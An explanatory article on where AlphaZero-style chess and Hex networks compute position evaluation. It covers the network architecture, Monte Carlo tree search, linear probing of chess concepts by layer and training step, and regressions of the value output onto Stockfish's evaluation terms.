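# Where AlphaZero-style game networks compute the value of a position

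## What do these networks compute, and what would it mean for evaluation to sit in one place?

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learns chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that the chess version overtook Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero. Much of the later research on how such programs work inside uses Leela because its networks are openly available.

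Any chess program needs some way to judge who stands better. In the Stockfish of 2016, a separate function does this. It adds up features such as material, pawn structure, mobility and king safety, each multiplied by a weight the programmers chose. Other code decides which moves to look at first. The division is not perfectly clean, because the sum is reliable only in quiet positions, and a small extra search has to settle any pending captures and checks before the program computes the sum. But someone who thinks Stockfish undervalues king safety can still raise its weight without changing the move-ordering code.

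AlphaZero has no such list. One neural network produces both the move suggestions and the evaluation, and the two share most of their computation. It is an empirical question whether that network contains a part like Stockfish's evaluation function that one could find and edit, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as "a part".

### One network, two outputs

The network takes a position $s$ and returns two things:

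$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights, and the vector $\mathbf{p}$ holds a probability for each move. The position value $v$ is a number between -1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game for the side to move, where -1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and 1 is a win.

For chess, the input is a stack of 119 grids of 8×8. Each position takes 14 grids, of which twelve mark where each type of piece stands for each side and two record repetitions. The input includes the current position and the seven before it, which makes 112 grids. The last seven grids hold castling rights, the side to move and two move counters. The move output is also laid out as a board, with 73 kinds of movement from each of the 64 squares, or 4,672 candidate moves. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.

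The trunk, a long stack of layers between the input and output, does most of the computation. Two small heads take the trunk's final activations (the numbers its last layer puts out) as input. The policy head turns them into move probabilities, and the value head turns them into the position value. The heads share the trunk but have separate weights.

Leela's value head gives three probabilities, for a win, a draw and a loss, instead of a single number, because a single number would be near 0 both for a dead draw and for a position that either side might win. The search still needs one number. According to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, an explainer from Leela's developers, the simplest way to get it is to subtract the loss probability from the win probability.

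### How the search uses both outputs

In normal play, the program picks a move by running a Monte Carlo tree search rather than relying on either output alone. The search grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes the procedure for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that AlphaZero generalises, and Leela follows it closely.

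Each pass through the tree, called a simulation, begins at the position on the board. At every step it follows the move $a$ with the highest score under this rule:

$$Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}$$

$Q_a$ is the average of the evaluations the search has collected below that move. $P_a$ is the probability from the policy head. $n_a$ is the number of times the search has taken the move, and $N$ is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant $c$ sets how much weight exploration gets.

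In a made-up example of how the two terms trade off, $c = 1$ and a position's moves have 100 visits between them. Move A has a prior probability of 0.50, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16. Move B has a prior of 0.05, 4 visits and an average value of 0.05, so it scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, and the search visits A next. If B's average value were 0.30, B would score 0.40 and get the next visits instead. After twenty more visits to B, its exploration term would fall to about 0.02, and nearly all of its score would come from $Q$. The search therefore relies on the policy head to choose moves early on, then keeps visiting those with high accumulated values.

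When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The policy head supplies the priors for the moves from that position. The search passes the value head's output back along the path, switching its sign at each step because what is good for one player is bad for the other, and includes it in the average $Q$ of every move on the path. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training. In matches, it played the move with the most visits after each search.

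Traditional chess programs pass the value of the best reply up the tree, and Silver and colleagues point out that this also passes up the largest errors. Averaging over many positions instead lets errors cancel. The evaluation the program acts on pools hundreds of network calls, so it can be good even where single values of $v$ are poor. Research on the inside of the network mostly sets the search aside and studies a single pass, from board to $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$.

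### Training, and where the result comes from

The program plays games against itself, with the search choosing the moves for both sides. Every position from those games becomes a training example with two targets: $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of visits that the search gave to each move, and $z$, the result of the game. Training adjusts the weights to shrink this loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

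The first term is the squared error of the value. If the network gave $v = 0.4$, this error is 0.36 if the player went on to win and 1.96 if the player lost. The second term is the cross-entropy between the search's visit shares and the policy's probabilities, which is smallest when the two distributions match. The last term penalises large weights to limit overfitting (its $c$ is a different constant from the $c$ in the search rule). Leela also trains its policy head on visit shares and its value head on final results.

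Errors in either output change the trunk's weights. The loss neither encourages the network to compute the two outputs separately nor forces it to compute them together.

The two heads' training targets also depend on each other. A move collects visits largely because the positions after it got good values, so a policy head that learns to match $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ indirectly learns from the value head's evaluations. The policy head helps select the moves in the games that produce $z$, so $v$ predicts how this particular player will do against itself, not the result under perfect play. The targets alone therefore make a clean split between proposing moves and evaluating positions a bit less natural than the two-headed diagram suggests.

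Hand-written code outside the network defines what counts as winning. When a game ends, this code applies the rules of chess and sets $z$ to -1, 0 or 1. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) note in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela's search also uses the rules to score checkmates, stalemates and draws exactly, without calling the network. The network supplies a learned forecast for positions where the rules don't yet determine the result.

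Practical shortcuts slightly loosen the link between the value head's training targets and the results of games played to the end. AlphaZero's training code declared very long chess games drawn. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examined a training run in which only 20% of self-play games went to their natural end. In the other 80%, a player resigned once its expected score dropped to 5% or below, so the program's own evaluation helped to determine the result that the value head trained on. The designers of AlphaGo Zero checked for mistaken resignations by turning resignation off in a tenth of the games, and they set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations gave up a game the player could have won.

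### The two networks that researchers have opened up

Most of the evidence comes from two designs. The AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied has a trunk of 20 layers, an opening convolution and then a series of residual blocks. After each layer the network holds 256 numbers for every square, or 8×8×256 = 16,384 activations. A block computes something new from the activations it receives and adds it to them:

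$$\mathbf{h}^{l} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{h}^{l-1} + g^{l}(\mathbf{h}^{l-1})\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}^l$ is the set of activations after layer $l$, $g^l$ is a pair of convolutions, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each block adds to the existing activations, so information from early layers can reach the last layer. Each convolution combines a square only with its immediate neighbours, so information spreads one square per convolution. Layer 4 is the first layer where the activations at one corner can depend on a piece in the opposite corner, so the network cannot finish a judgement that depends on a bishop's long diagonal before then.

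Most of the causal experiments study T82, a Leela network with about 95 million parameters. It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It treats each of the 64 squares as one token and carries a vector of 768 numbers for each square through 15 layers. In each layer, an attention step with 24 heads lets every square draw information from every other square, and a feed-forward step then processes each square separately. Both steps add their results to the squares' vectors, which are called the residual stream. An extra module compresses the whole board into a single summary vector and uses it to adjust which squares exchange information.

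Its value head is tiny by comparison. It takes the trunk's final output, a vector of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. A small layer, the same for every square, cuts each vector to 32 numbers, and the head joins these into a list of 2,048. A second layer reduces the list to 128 numbers, and a final linear layer turns those into three scores, which a softmax converts into probabilities of win, draw and loss. Multiplying out these sizes gives roughly 287,000 weights, about 0.3% of the network. AlphaGo Zero has similar proportions, with around 93,000 weights in its value head and almost 1.2 million in a single residual block.

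The value head first cuts each square's vector from 768 to 32 separately, and combines the squares only afterwards, in the layer of 128 units. If the value of a position depends on a pin, for example, or on whether three pieces can reach the enemy king together, then either the trunk has already computed this and stored it in the squares' vectors, or the head has to compute it in one modest hidden layer. The first seems far more likely, but the architecture alone does not prove it.

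T82's policy head builds a "source" vector and a "target" vector for every square and multiplies them together to score each pair of squares a piece might move between. Pawn promotions need some extra machinery. T82 also has a small third head that predicts how many moves remain, which the search can use to prefer quicker wins.

Leela has since moved to a newer transformer, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). It has 191 million parameters and added over 100 Elo points (the standard scale of playing strength) to the engine compared with a convolutional network of similar size. Its value head first averages the 64 square vectors into one, which leaves even less for the head to compute. Results on T82 may not carry over to this network in every detail.

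### Three meanings of "localized"

The claim that evaluation is localized in such a network could mean at least three things, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

In the simplest sense, evaluation sits in one place if it is a separate module with its own weights and a known position in the architecture. This can be checked by reading the design. AlphaZero-style networks meet this standard because they have a value head, and DeepMind's earlier Go programs used a whole separate network for the value. But this settles little about where the evaluation is computed. A value head with 0.3% of the weights may evaluate the position itself, or it may only read out an evaluation that the rest of the network has already computed.

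A second meaning is that evaluation becomes readable at a certain depth. Up to some layer the activations do not reveal who stands better, at least not in any simple form, and from then on they do. The usual instrument is the linear probe. A researcher picks a concept, which here means any function that assigns a number or a yes/no answer to a position: whether a player still has both bishops, for instance, or Stockfish's total score. The researcher then trains a simple model

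$$g(\mathbf{h}^l) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}^l + b$$

to predict the concept from the activations at layer $l$, and tests it on positions held out of the training. McGrath and colleagues, who found many human chess concepts readable in this way, pushed most of the weights in $\mathbf{w}$ towards zero to avoid overfitting. They also ran two controls. One probe tried to predict the concept straight from the board input, to show what the network's layers had added. Another tried to predict random numbers, to make sure that the probes could not simply fit anything.

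Even a very accurate probe needs careful interpretation. The position determines its own evaluation, so in information-theoretic terms the input already contains the answer and no layer can add to it. A probe measures whether the network has put that information into a form that a simple model can use. It also measures a correlation, as McGrath and colleagues say, so it can succeed on a layer that encodes a value even if nothing later in the network uses that value.

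Layer-by-layer readout, often called the logit lens, doesn't require training a new model. It feeds an intermediate layer's activations into one of the network's own output heads to show what the network would output if it stopped there. This takes some care with Leela because the network rescales its activations after every step. Sandmann and colleagues handled this by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero while keeping the rescaling, then passing the result through the policy head. The same method works in principle with the value head. A clear result at layer 10 is good evidence that usable information is present by that layer, but a muddled result is weaker evidence of absence, since the head was trained on the final layer's activations and an earlier layer may hold the same information in a format the head can't use.

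In the third, functional sense, evaluation sits in one place if removing some component damages the evaluation but leaves move choice more or less intact. This is the most demanding of the three meanings and the closest to what people mean by a brain region "for" something. Probes cannot establish this causal claim, so one has to intervene on the network and measure both outputs.

Researchers intervene on these networks in three main ways. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, typically by setting it to zero, and record what changes. The component can be as large as a layer or as small as a single entry in one attention table, which controls how much one square takes from another. In activation patching, a gentler method, they run the network on two positions, often a puzzle and a copy with one piece added or removed, and copy the activations of one square at one layer from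 the altered run into the original run. If the output changes a lot, those activations carried something the output depends on. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations, such as one associated with king safety, and check whether the network's behaviour shifts accordingly.

An ablation supports a functional claim only if its effect is selective. Removing almost any late layer will probably hurt $v$, and if it hurts $\mathbf{p}$ just as much, the result isn't evidence about evaluation in particular. Convincing evidence would be a pair of components, one whose removal ruins $v$ but leaves $\mathbf{p}$ intact, and another whose removal does the reverse. The two kinds of damage are hard to compare, however, because damage to $v$ is measured as error in a predicted result and damage to $\mathbf{p}$ as lost probability on good moves. A drop in playing strength doesn't separate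 them, because the search combines both outputs during full play. An experimenter therefore has to choose a common scale, for instance by comparing each loss with the loss from removing a random component of similar size, and any claim that evaluation suffered "more" depends on that choice.

Evaluation can sit in one place in one of these three senses but not in the others. A probe might recover the position value almost perfectly at layer 12 from the same activations the policy head relies on, so evaluation would be readable there but not functionally separate. Or a component might matter only for the value yet contain nothing a linear probe can detect. A fully separable evaluator would have to meet all three criteria, so that one could identify, read and replace it without rebuilding the part that proposes moves. Stockfish's old evaluation function met all three by design.

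## Which chess concepts can be read from the shared layers, and how deep?

Stockfish's old evaluation function is a sum of named terms, so a researcher can compute its score for king safety or mobility in any position and look for that score inside AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues did this with 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, the version AlphaZero played in its matches. The 93 come from 13 basic scores, such as material, mobility, threats and the total. Each score has versions for the middlegame, the endgame and a blend of the two, and many also have versions for each side and for the difference between them. The researchers programmed another 116 concepts, most of them more specific, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen or how many isolated pawns a player has. AlphaZero trained without either list or any human games, so nothing in its training pushed it towards these categories.

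### One probe, worked through

The researchers took the positions from 100,000 human games drawn at random from the ChessBase archive. For each concept with a range of values, they trained probes on 100,000 positions, tuned them on another 30,000 and tested them on a final 30,000. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the data so that half the answers were yes. This left fewer training positions for rare concepts, but always at least 50,363.

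Take Stockfish's mobility score, which depends on how many squares each side's pieces attack. To look for it at layer 10, one first computes the score $c_n$ for every training position $n$. One then runs the same positions through AlphaZero and records the 16,384 activations $\mathbf{h}_n$ after layer 10. The probe has one weight per activation, plus a constant $b$, and training finds the values that minimise

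$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\left(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + \lambda|b|$$

The first term is the average squared error. The others are the penalty that keeps most weights at zero, so the probe has to make do with a small share of the activations. On the test positions, the score is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

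where $\hat{c}_m$ is the probe's prediction for test position $m$ and $\bar{c}$ is the average true value. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that four test positions have true scores of 3, -1, 0 and 2, and the probe predicts 2, -1, 1 and 2. The squared errors add up to 2. Always guessing the average, which is 1, would give squared errors of 10, so $r^2 = 1 - 2/10 = 0.8$. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescaled accuracy in the same spirit, so that 50% correct counts as 0 and 90% correct counts as 0.8.

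They trained a separate probe for every concept at every layer, and repeated this at many checkpoints (saved copies of the network) over a million training steps. This gives a grid of scores for each concept, by depth and training time. Probes for random numbers scored zero everywhere on the grid. Probes on the raw board input scored low for many concepts, and so did probes on an untrained network with random weights. The untrained network is an extra check because it spreads the 7,616 input numbers over 16,384 activations, which alone can make concepts easier to read with a linear probe.

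### What appears at which depth

For many concepts, the probe score is low at the trained network's input, climbs quickly over the first layers and levels off at around layer 10 of 20. Even Stockfish's total score reaches an $r^2$ above 0.75 by that layer. Other concepts follow different patterns, which are more informative about how the network works.

| Concept | How well a sparse linear probe recovers it in the trained network |
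|---|---|
| One side's piece count | Well at every depth, including the raw input |
| Difference in piece count | Better with depth |
| Whether a player is in check, or can capture the enemy queen | Better over the first layers |
| Bishop pair | Best in the middle to late layers |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | Better all the way through the network |
| Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance | Best at an early layer, then much worse |
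| Number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as their only bishop | Poorly at every depth |

The entry for the bishop pair is based on *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), which also describes the bishop pair as one of the concepts that become clearest only very late in training.

Probe accuracy for checks and captures climbs over the early layers because each convolution reaches only one square in each direction. A probe at the first layers can detect a threat to the queen only if the attacker is nearby. McGrath and colleagues found the same limit when they broke each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without using a list of concepts. One pattern in the first layer marked diagonal moves, but only up to three squares long. Another, in layer 3, counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square.

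A position contains a mate threat if the opponent could give mate at once if the player to move passed. Mate threats become readable in later layers because the network must compute what the opponent could do with a free move and whether the king could escape. McGrath and colleagues take the result as evidence that the network computes at least one move ahead within a single pass, instead of leaving all lookahead to the search.

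Threats, material and imbalance are the most interesting concepts for locating evaluation, because they are terms in Stockfish's evaluation but become harder to read by the last layer before the heads. (Imbalance compares the mix of piece types on each side, and scores a pair of bishops higher than a bishop and a knight.) McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses these quantities in further calculations and then drops them, or re-encodes them in a form that a linear probe can't read. Either way, they seem to be intermediate results rather than direct inputs to the heads. Someone who probed only the last layer would have wrongly concluded that AlphaZero doesn't compute them.

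How easily material can be read from the later layers depends on how it is defined. Stockfish's material score adjusts the value of pieces to the situation, and after about 100,000 training steps it becomes harder to read from those layers. AlphaZero seems to learn its own way of valuing material, which fits what chess players had noticed in its games. With a plain piece count, where a queen is worth 9 points and a pawn 1, the difference between the two sides gets easier to read with depth. A linear probe with unlimited weights could compute this difference exactly from the raw input by adding up the pieces, but the sparse probe can use only a small part of the board. Its success at later layers therefore shows that the network has gathered the difference into a few activations.

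Pawn concepts make up a disproportionate share of the failures, and a few concepts score close to zero everywhere. Sparsity may be the cause here too, since there are more pawns than any other type of piece and they stand on many different squares. So a low score for a pawn concept is weak evidence that AlphaZero ignores it.

### When the concepts appear in training

For many concepts, the scores stay low at every depth until about 32,000 training steps and then rise fast. The network's play changes over the same period, shifting toward standard opening moves between roughly 25,000 and 60,000 steps. In the 2022 journal version of the study, McGrath and colleagues report that the 32,000-step network won all 100 games against the 16,000-step one. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, compared games between these versions before seeing the other results. He found that the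 earlier network evaluated material only crudely, while the later one evaluated it soundly. He attributed the next gain, up to 64,000 steps, mainly to better evaluation of king safety.

Repeating the procedure on a second training run, which started from different random weights, gave closely matching grids. But in the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, one run's policy head gave 92.8% to the knight move that begins the Berlin defence, while another gave it 5.5% and put 89.2% on a pawn move that chess theorists consider about as good. So the order in which the layers build up these concepts seems fairly stable for this architecture, even where the networks choose different moves.

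### What the second half of the trunk is doing

McGrath and colleagues give two possible explanations for the plateau at layer 10. One is that the later layers select a move, which would fit with the first half of the trunk assessing the position. The other is that the later layers compute things that were not on the researchers' list of concepts. The probes can't distinguish between these explanations because they test only for concepts on the list. Most of the patterns that the researchers extracted from the later layers without such a list remain unexplained.

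A different chess network shows a much steeper decline. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) probed a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. The study tested for six strategic themes, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight), at four of the network's 18 layers. The best probes were right about 80–85% of the time in the early layers, but accuracy typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15, compared with 50% for random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

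The data support the narrow point that human strategic themes can be easier to read early in a chess network than late, but not Lomasov and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. The drop in probe accuracy fits equally well with the network no longer using a theme in its later layers, as McGrath and colleagues propose for threats and material. The probes also had little training data, since the standard-chess positions came from a test suite of only 1,500. A more flexible probe that read all of a layer's activations together reached 57–67% accuracy, compared with 77–86% for the sparse linear probe, though with enough data it should have done at least as well. Some of the missing accuracy may therefore reflect the probes' training rather than the network.

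### Hex: the same template at different depths

Hex allows a cleaner test of what determines depth. Two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own two edges of the board with a chain. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied an AlphaZero-style agent for the 9×9 board, with an eight-layer trunk. The concepts were nine patterns that Hex players learn. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the owner can take the other and the pieces still connect.

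The researchers put each pattern on the board in two settings. In the short-term setting, the pattern also connects to the player's edges, so using it correctly wins the game. In the long-term setting, it stands alone and is merely useful. For the boards without the pattern, they scattered its pieces at random, keeping the number of pieces the same. As a control, they shuffled the cells of every board in the same fixed way, which preserves all the information but destroys the geometry of Hex. They then subtracted probe accuracy on the shuffled boards from probe accuracy on the real ones.

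Lovering and colleagues found that probes read the long-term concepts best from the middle layers and the short-term ones best from the final layers. The same was true of smaller agents with two and four layers. The best depth for reading a concept therefore depends on what a board pattern means for the current game as well as on its shape. The researchers conjecture that deciding whether a bridge wins at once may require information from the whole board, which takes more layers to collect. Their other conjecture is that short-term concepts may sit near the output because they feed directly into the choice of move. Only the second would suggest any separation between assessing a position and choosing a move, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two conjectures. Lovering and colleagues see a similar ordering in the chess results, with check readable later in the network than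 material imbalance, though they call this an informal reading of the plots.

They also tested whether the agent could use each concept. For each of the seven patterns that help their owner, they built boards on which the agent had to respond correctly to a series of forcing moves or lose. By the end of training it could use all seven. The other two patterns mark cells that nobody should fill, such as dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. For these, they tested whether the agent left the cells alone as it played the game out against itself, and it still wasted moves in about 25% of the tests. The training target explains this quite well, because the agent isn't trained to win quickly and so has little reason to avoid a pointless move once nearly every move leads to a win. The probes for dead cells also did worse than those for most other concepts.

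The agent's results with search began to improve before those of the policy head alone, and before the probes could find the concepts in the network. The search seems to have found the winning responses first, and the network then absorbed them by learning to match the search's choices. This suggests that the policy target is an important source of the concepts in the shared layers. The value head may also have contributed, because the search used its estimates from the start.

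### Concepts that grandmasters did not have

Finding knowledge that isn't on any human list requires a method that doesn't start from one. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from AlphaZero's search. For a given position, the researchers compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines it had explored and rated lower. They then looked for a direction, involving as few activations as possible, along which positions in the preferred line scored higher than those in the rejected lines at every step. Such a direction represents something that the better plan increases. They also allowed for directions that represent something the better plan avoids.

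To choose which layers to search for new concepts, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's own games and the same number from grandmaster games through the network. They then counted how many independent directions the activations covered in each layer. AlphaZero's games covered more directions than the human games at the last layer of the trunk (8,269 against 7,857) and in the policy head (6,771 against 6,544), so the researchers searched those two layers. A greater variety of positions doesn't explain the gap, because AlphaZero's games covered slightly fewer directions at the input (728 against 730). Two other layers, which appear to belong to the value head given their sizes of 64 and 256 units, showed almost no difference between the two sets of games.

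Schut and colleagues required that each candidate concept be teachable to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's top move in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They eliminated 97.6% of the candidates because they found no such earlier version. Of the concepts that remained after the teaching test, they dropped 27.1% because directions from human games could describe them about as well as directions from AlphaZero's games.

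Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the rest. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. In total, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward, and all four improved. In one example, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop just to provoke a pawn move, then retreats. The pawn move weakens the cover around Black's king, which later justifies giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight.

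The gain is encouraging, but with only four grandmasters and no comparison group, we can't tell whether the specific concepts caused it. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the lesson may have primed the players to look for odd moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The finding about the network is better supported than the one about the grandmasters. The last shared layer contains teachable patterns that distinguish better plans from worse ones, so the end of the trunk does more than pass on concepts that were complete by layer 10. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the same approach to Leela.

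These concepts are hard to classify as either evaluation or move choice, because the search selects a line partly for the high scores the value head gives its positions and partly for the high probabilities the policy head gives its moves. The teaching test measured only whether the student picked the same move, so it doesn't show whether the student's position values also improved.

### Readable does not mean used

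The main objection to all this evidence, as with any probing evidence, is that a layer might contain an accurate king-safety score that no later layer uses.

McGrath and colleagues compare the early layers to decryption, which makes information easier to read without adding any. A scrambled or encrypted photograph contains the same information as the original, but a person can make sense of only the original. The 2022 version ties this idea to a formal measure called predictive V-information, the amount of information that an observer with limited tools can extract. For an observer limited to linear functions, it is proportional to the $r^2$ of the best linear probe, so a score that rises from layer 3 to layer 8 means that the concept has become more accessible to such an observer.

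The trunk's final output goes to the two heads, which are small and fairly simple, so a linear probe is a reasonable stand-in for them. If the probe can't recover a concept there, the heads probably don't use it directly. The output of layer 5 goes to the remaining 15 layers, which can decode far more than a linear probe can. A low probe score in the middle of the network is therefore much weaker evidence that a concept is unused than a low score at the end.

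High scores can also mislead, because the probe may have found something that merely correlates with the concept. For example, kings tend to be safer once the queens are off the board, so a probe could predict king safety partly from whether queens are present. Testing on new positions doesn't reveal this, since the same correlation holds there. Scores for composite concepts are even harder to interpret. Stockfish's threat score combines which threats exist with how much each one matters, and AlphaZero might detect every threat but weigh them differently. The good results for specific threats, such as capturing the queen, make that plausible. There is also no $r^2$ threshold above which a concept counts as present.

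Some studies come closer to showing whether networks use these concepts. The Hex tests show that the agent can act on a concept, but Lovering and colleagues did not check whether failing to represent a pattern on a particular board leads to a mistake on that board. Sandmann and colleagues applied Stockfish's concepts to Leela and measured move preferences instead of representations. They used the move probabilities at each layer to calculate how much the favoured moves would change each concept. This connects the concepts to the policy output, although a move that improves mobility may have been chosen for some other reason.

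To show that the network uses a concept, a researcher has to change the concept and see how the outputs change. This is difficult in chess because changing one concept can also change another. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from an attacker, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Editing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that no real position produces, and then its outputs may mean very little.

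## What is the value output made of, and where does it become readable?

A probe can show that a layer encodes king safety, but not how much king safety contributes to the position's value. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the value head's output from a handful of human concepts.

### Predicting the value from human concepts

For each position, McGrath and colleagues calculated a few concept scores $\mathbf{c}$ from the board, multiplied each by a weight, and squeezed the sum into the range from -1 to 1:

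$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{c} + b)$$

The squeezing function, tanh, is also the last step of AlphaZero's own value head. The researchers fitted the weights to minimize the average absolute difference between $\hat{v}$ and AlphaZero's $v$ over 100,000 positions from human games. They fitted a new set at each checkpoint, so the weights show how the value output changed during AlphaZero's training.

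The simplest version used five concepts: the differences between the two sides in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Suppose, with made-up weights, that a pawn counts for 0.2, a knight for 0.6 and a queen for 1.8. The value for a player who has won a knight for two pawns is then tanh(0.6 - 0.4), or about 0.20, and for a player who is a queen ahead it is tanh(1.8), or about 0.95. Dividing every weight by the pawn's gives piece values on the usual chess scale, here 3 for the knight and 9 for the queen. In the real regression, the piece values came close to the conventional ones after AlphaZero had trained for about 128,000 steps, although nobody had given it those numbers.

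The researchers minimised absolute errors because squared errors gave piece weights that were systematically too low. This is probably because many positions arise halfway through an exchange, when one side is briefly a queen ahead and about to lose its own. AlphaZero's value hardly changes in such positions, but the piece count is off by a queen, so squaring the errors gives these positions enough influence to lower the weights.

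A second version used six of Stockfish's scores: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space (roughly, how much safe room a side has behind its pawns). The researchers divided each score by its standard deviation. Each weight therefore reflects the effect of a typical difference in that concept, which makes the six weights comparable. The 2021 preprint and the 2022 version differ slightly in how they describe the order in which the concepts gained weight.

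| Concept | 2021 preprint | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Gains weight from 16,000 steps | Differs from zero at 2,000 steps, and grows mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 |
| Mobility, king safety, threats | Gain weight from 32,000 steps | Differ from zero only after 8,000 steps, and grow substantially from 32,000 |
| Space | Low weight, and late | Differs from zero at 2,000 steps |
| Imbalance | Small negative weight | Small weight at 32,000 steps, then back to about zero |

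The 2022 version is more reliable because it averages over three training runs and gives confidence intervals. The two accounts of material are compatible, since a weight can be statistically detectable long before it is large. The place of space in the order looks less certain. In both versions, the main order is material first, followed by mobility, king safety and threats. This order also fits Kramnik's impressions of the games between checkpoints.

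The main text of both versions gives the regression's weights but no measure of fit, so it is hard to say how much of the value the six concepts leave unexplained. They must leave some of it unexplained, because the model adds up the concepts separately. An exposed king is very dangerous when the opponent has a queen and two rooks nearby, but often harmless in an endgame. Stockfish's scores already adjust for the phase of the game, which captures part of this, but a weighted sum of them can't capture the difference between an attack that works and a nearly identical one that fails. AlphaZero's strength presumably depends a good deal on telling such cases apart.

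### Why a good fit would not locate the evaluation

Even a perfect fit would describe only the output, because the regression uses nothing from inside the network. Stockfish's code computes the concept scores from the board, and AlphaZero contributes a single number per position, $v$. If two networks gave the same $v$ everywhere but computed it in entirely different ways, the regression would return identical weights for both.

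The weights also depend on which concepts and positions the researchers chose. A side with more pieces usually has more mobility, so the two scores overlap and the regression divides the weight between them. Leaving out mobility would probably raise the weight on material without any change in AlphaZero. The preprint's claim that the value function begins to "use" material at 16,000 steps is therefore too strong. The regression shows only that material predicts the value from about then on.

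The regression and the layer probes can give quite different results. Three Stockfish scores, imbalance, threats and material, become harder to read from the later layers. Imbalance gets almost no weight in the regression, which McGrath and colleagues note is consistent with it playing no direct role in the evaluation. But threats and material do help to predict the value. A concept can therefore predict $v$ well without being easy to read from the activations that the value head receives. For material, this is probably because the head relies on AlphaZero's own way of counting it, which is similar enough to Stockfish's for one to predict the other.

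### Stockfish's total score as a stand-in for the value

Of all the concepts McGrath and colleagues probed for, Stockfish's total score comes closest to a judgement of who stands better. The probe's $r^2$ for this score at layer 10 stays very low until about 16,000 training steps, reaches 0.75 by 64,000 and stops improving at around 128,000. An $r^2$ of 0.75 means the probe's typical error is half the standard deviation of the scores. That's accurate enough to separate clearly winning positions from clearly losing ones, but too coarse to rank two roughly level positions.

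The missing quarter could come from the probe's sparsity, from features that Stockfish counts but the network doesn't compute, or from positions that AlphaZero evaluates differently.

McGrath and colleagues found signs of the last of these in the probe's worst errors. They examined the 0.05% of test positions (about 15 of 30,000) where the probe at layer 10 of the fully trained network had the largest errors. In 12 of them, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

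The pattern probably arises because the two programs search differently. Suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White can recapture. A plain material count puts White a queen behind. This doesn't hurt Stockfish, because its search resolves pending captures anyway. AlphaZero's search may stop at this position and use the network's value for it, so the network itself has to account for the recapture. Although the probe was trained to reproduce Stockfish's number, its output in these positions shifted towards the evaluation AlphaZero needs.

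This is some of the better evidence that the middle of the trunk holds an evaluation and not just the information needed to compute one. The activations at layer 10 seem to reflect what the position will be worth after the recapture. But the evidence comes from a dozen extreme cases, and McGrath and colleagues accept that most probe errors may be ordinary failures of the probe. They do note that this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, and that they did not tune the cutoff.

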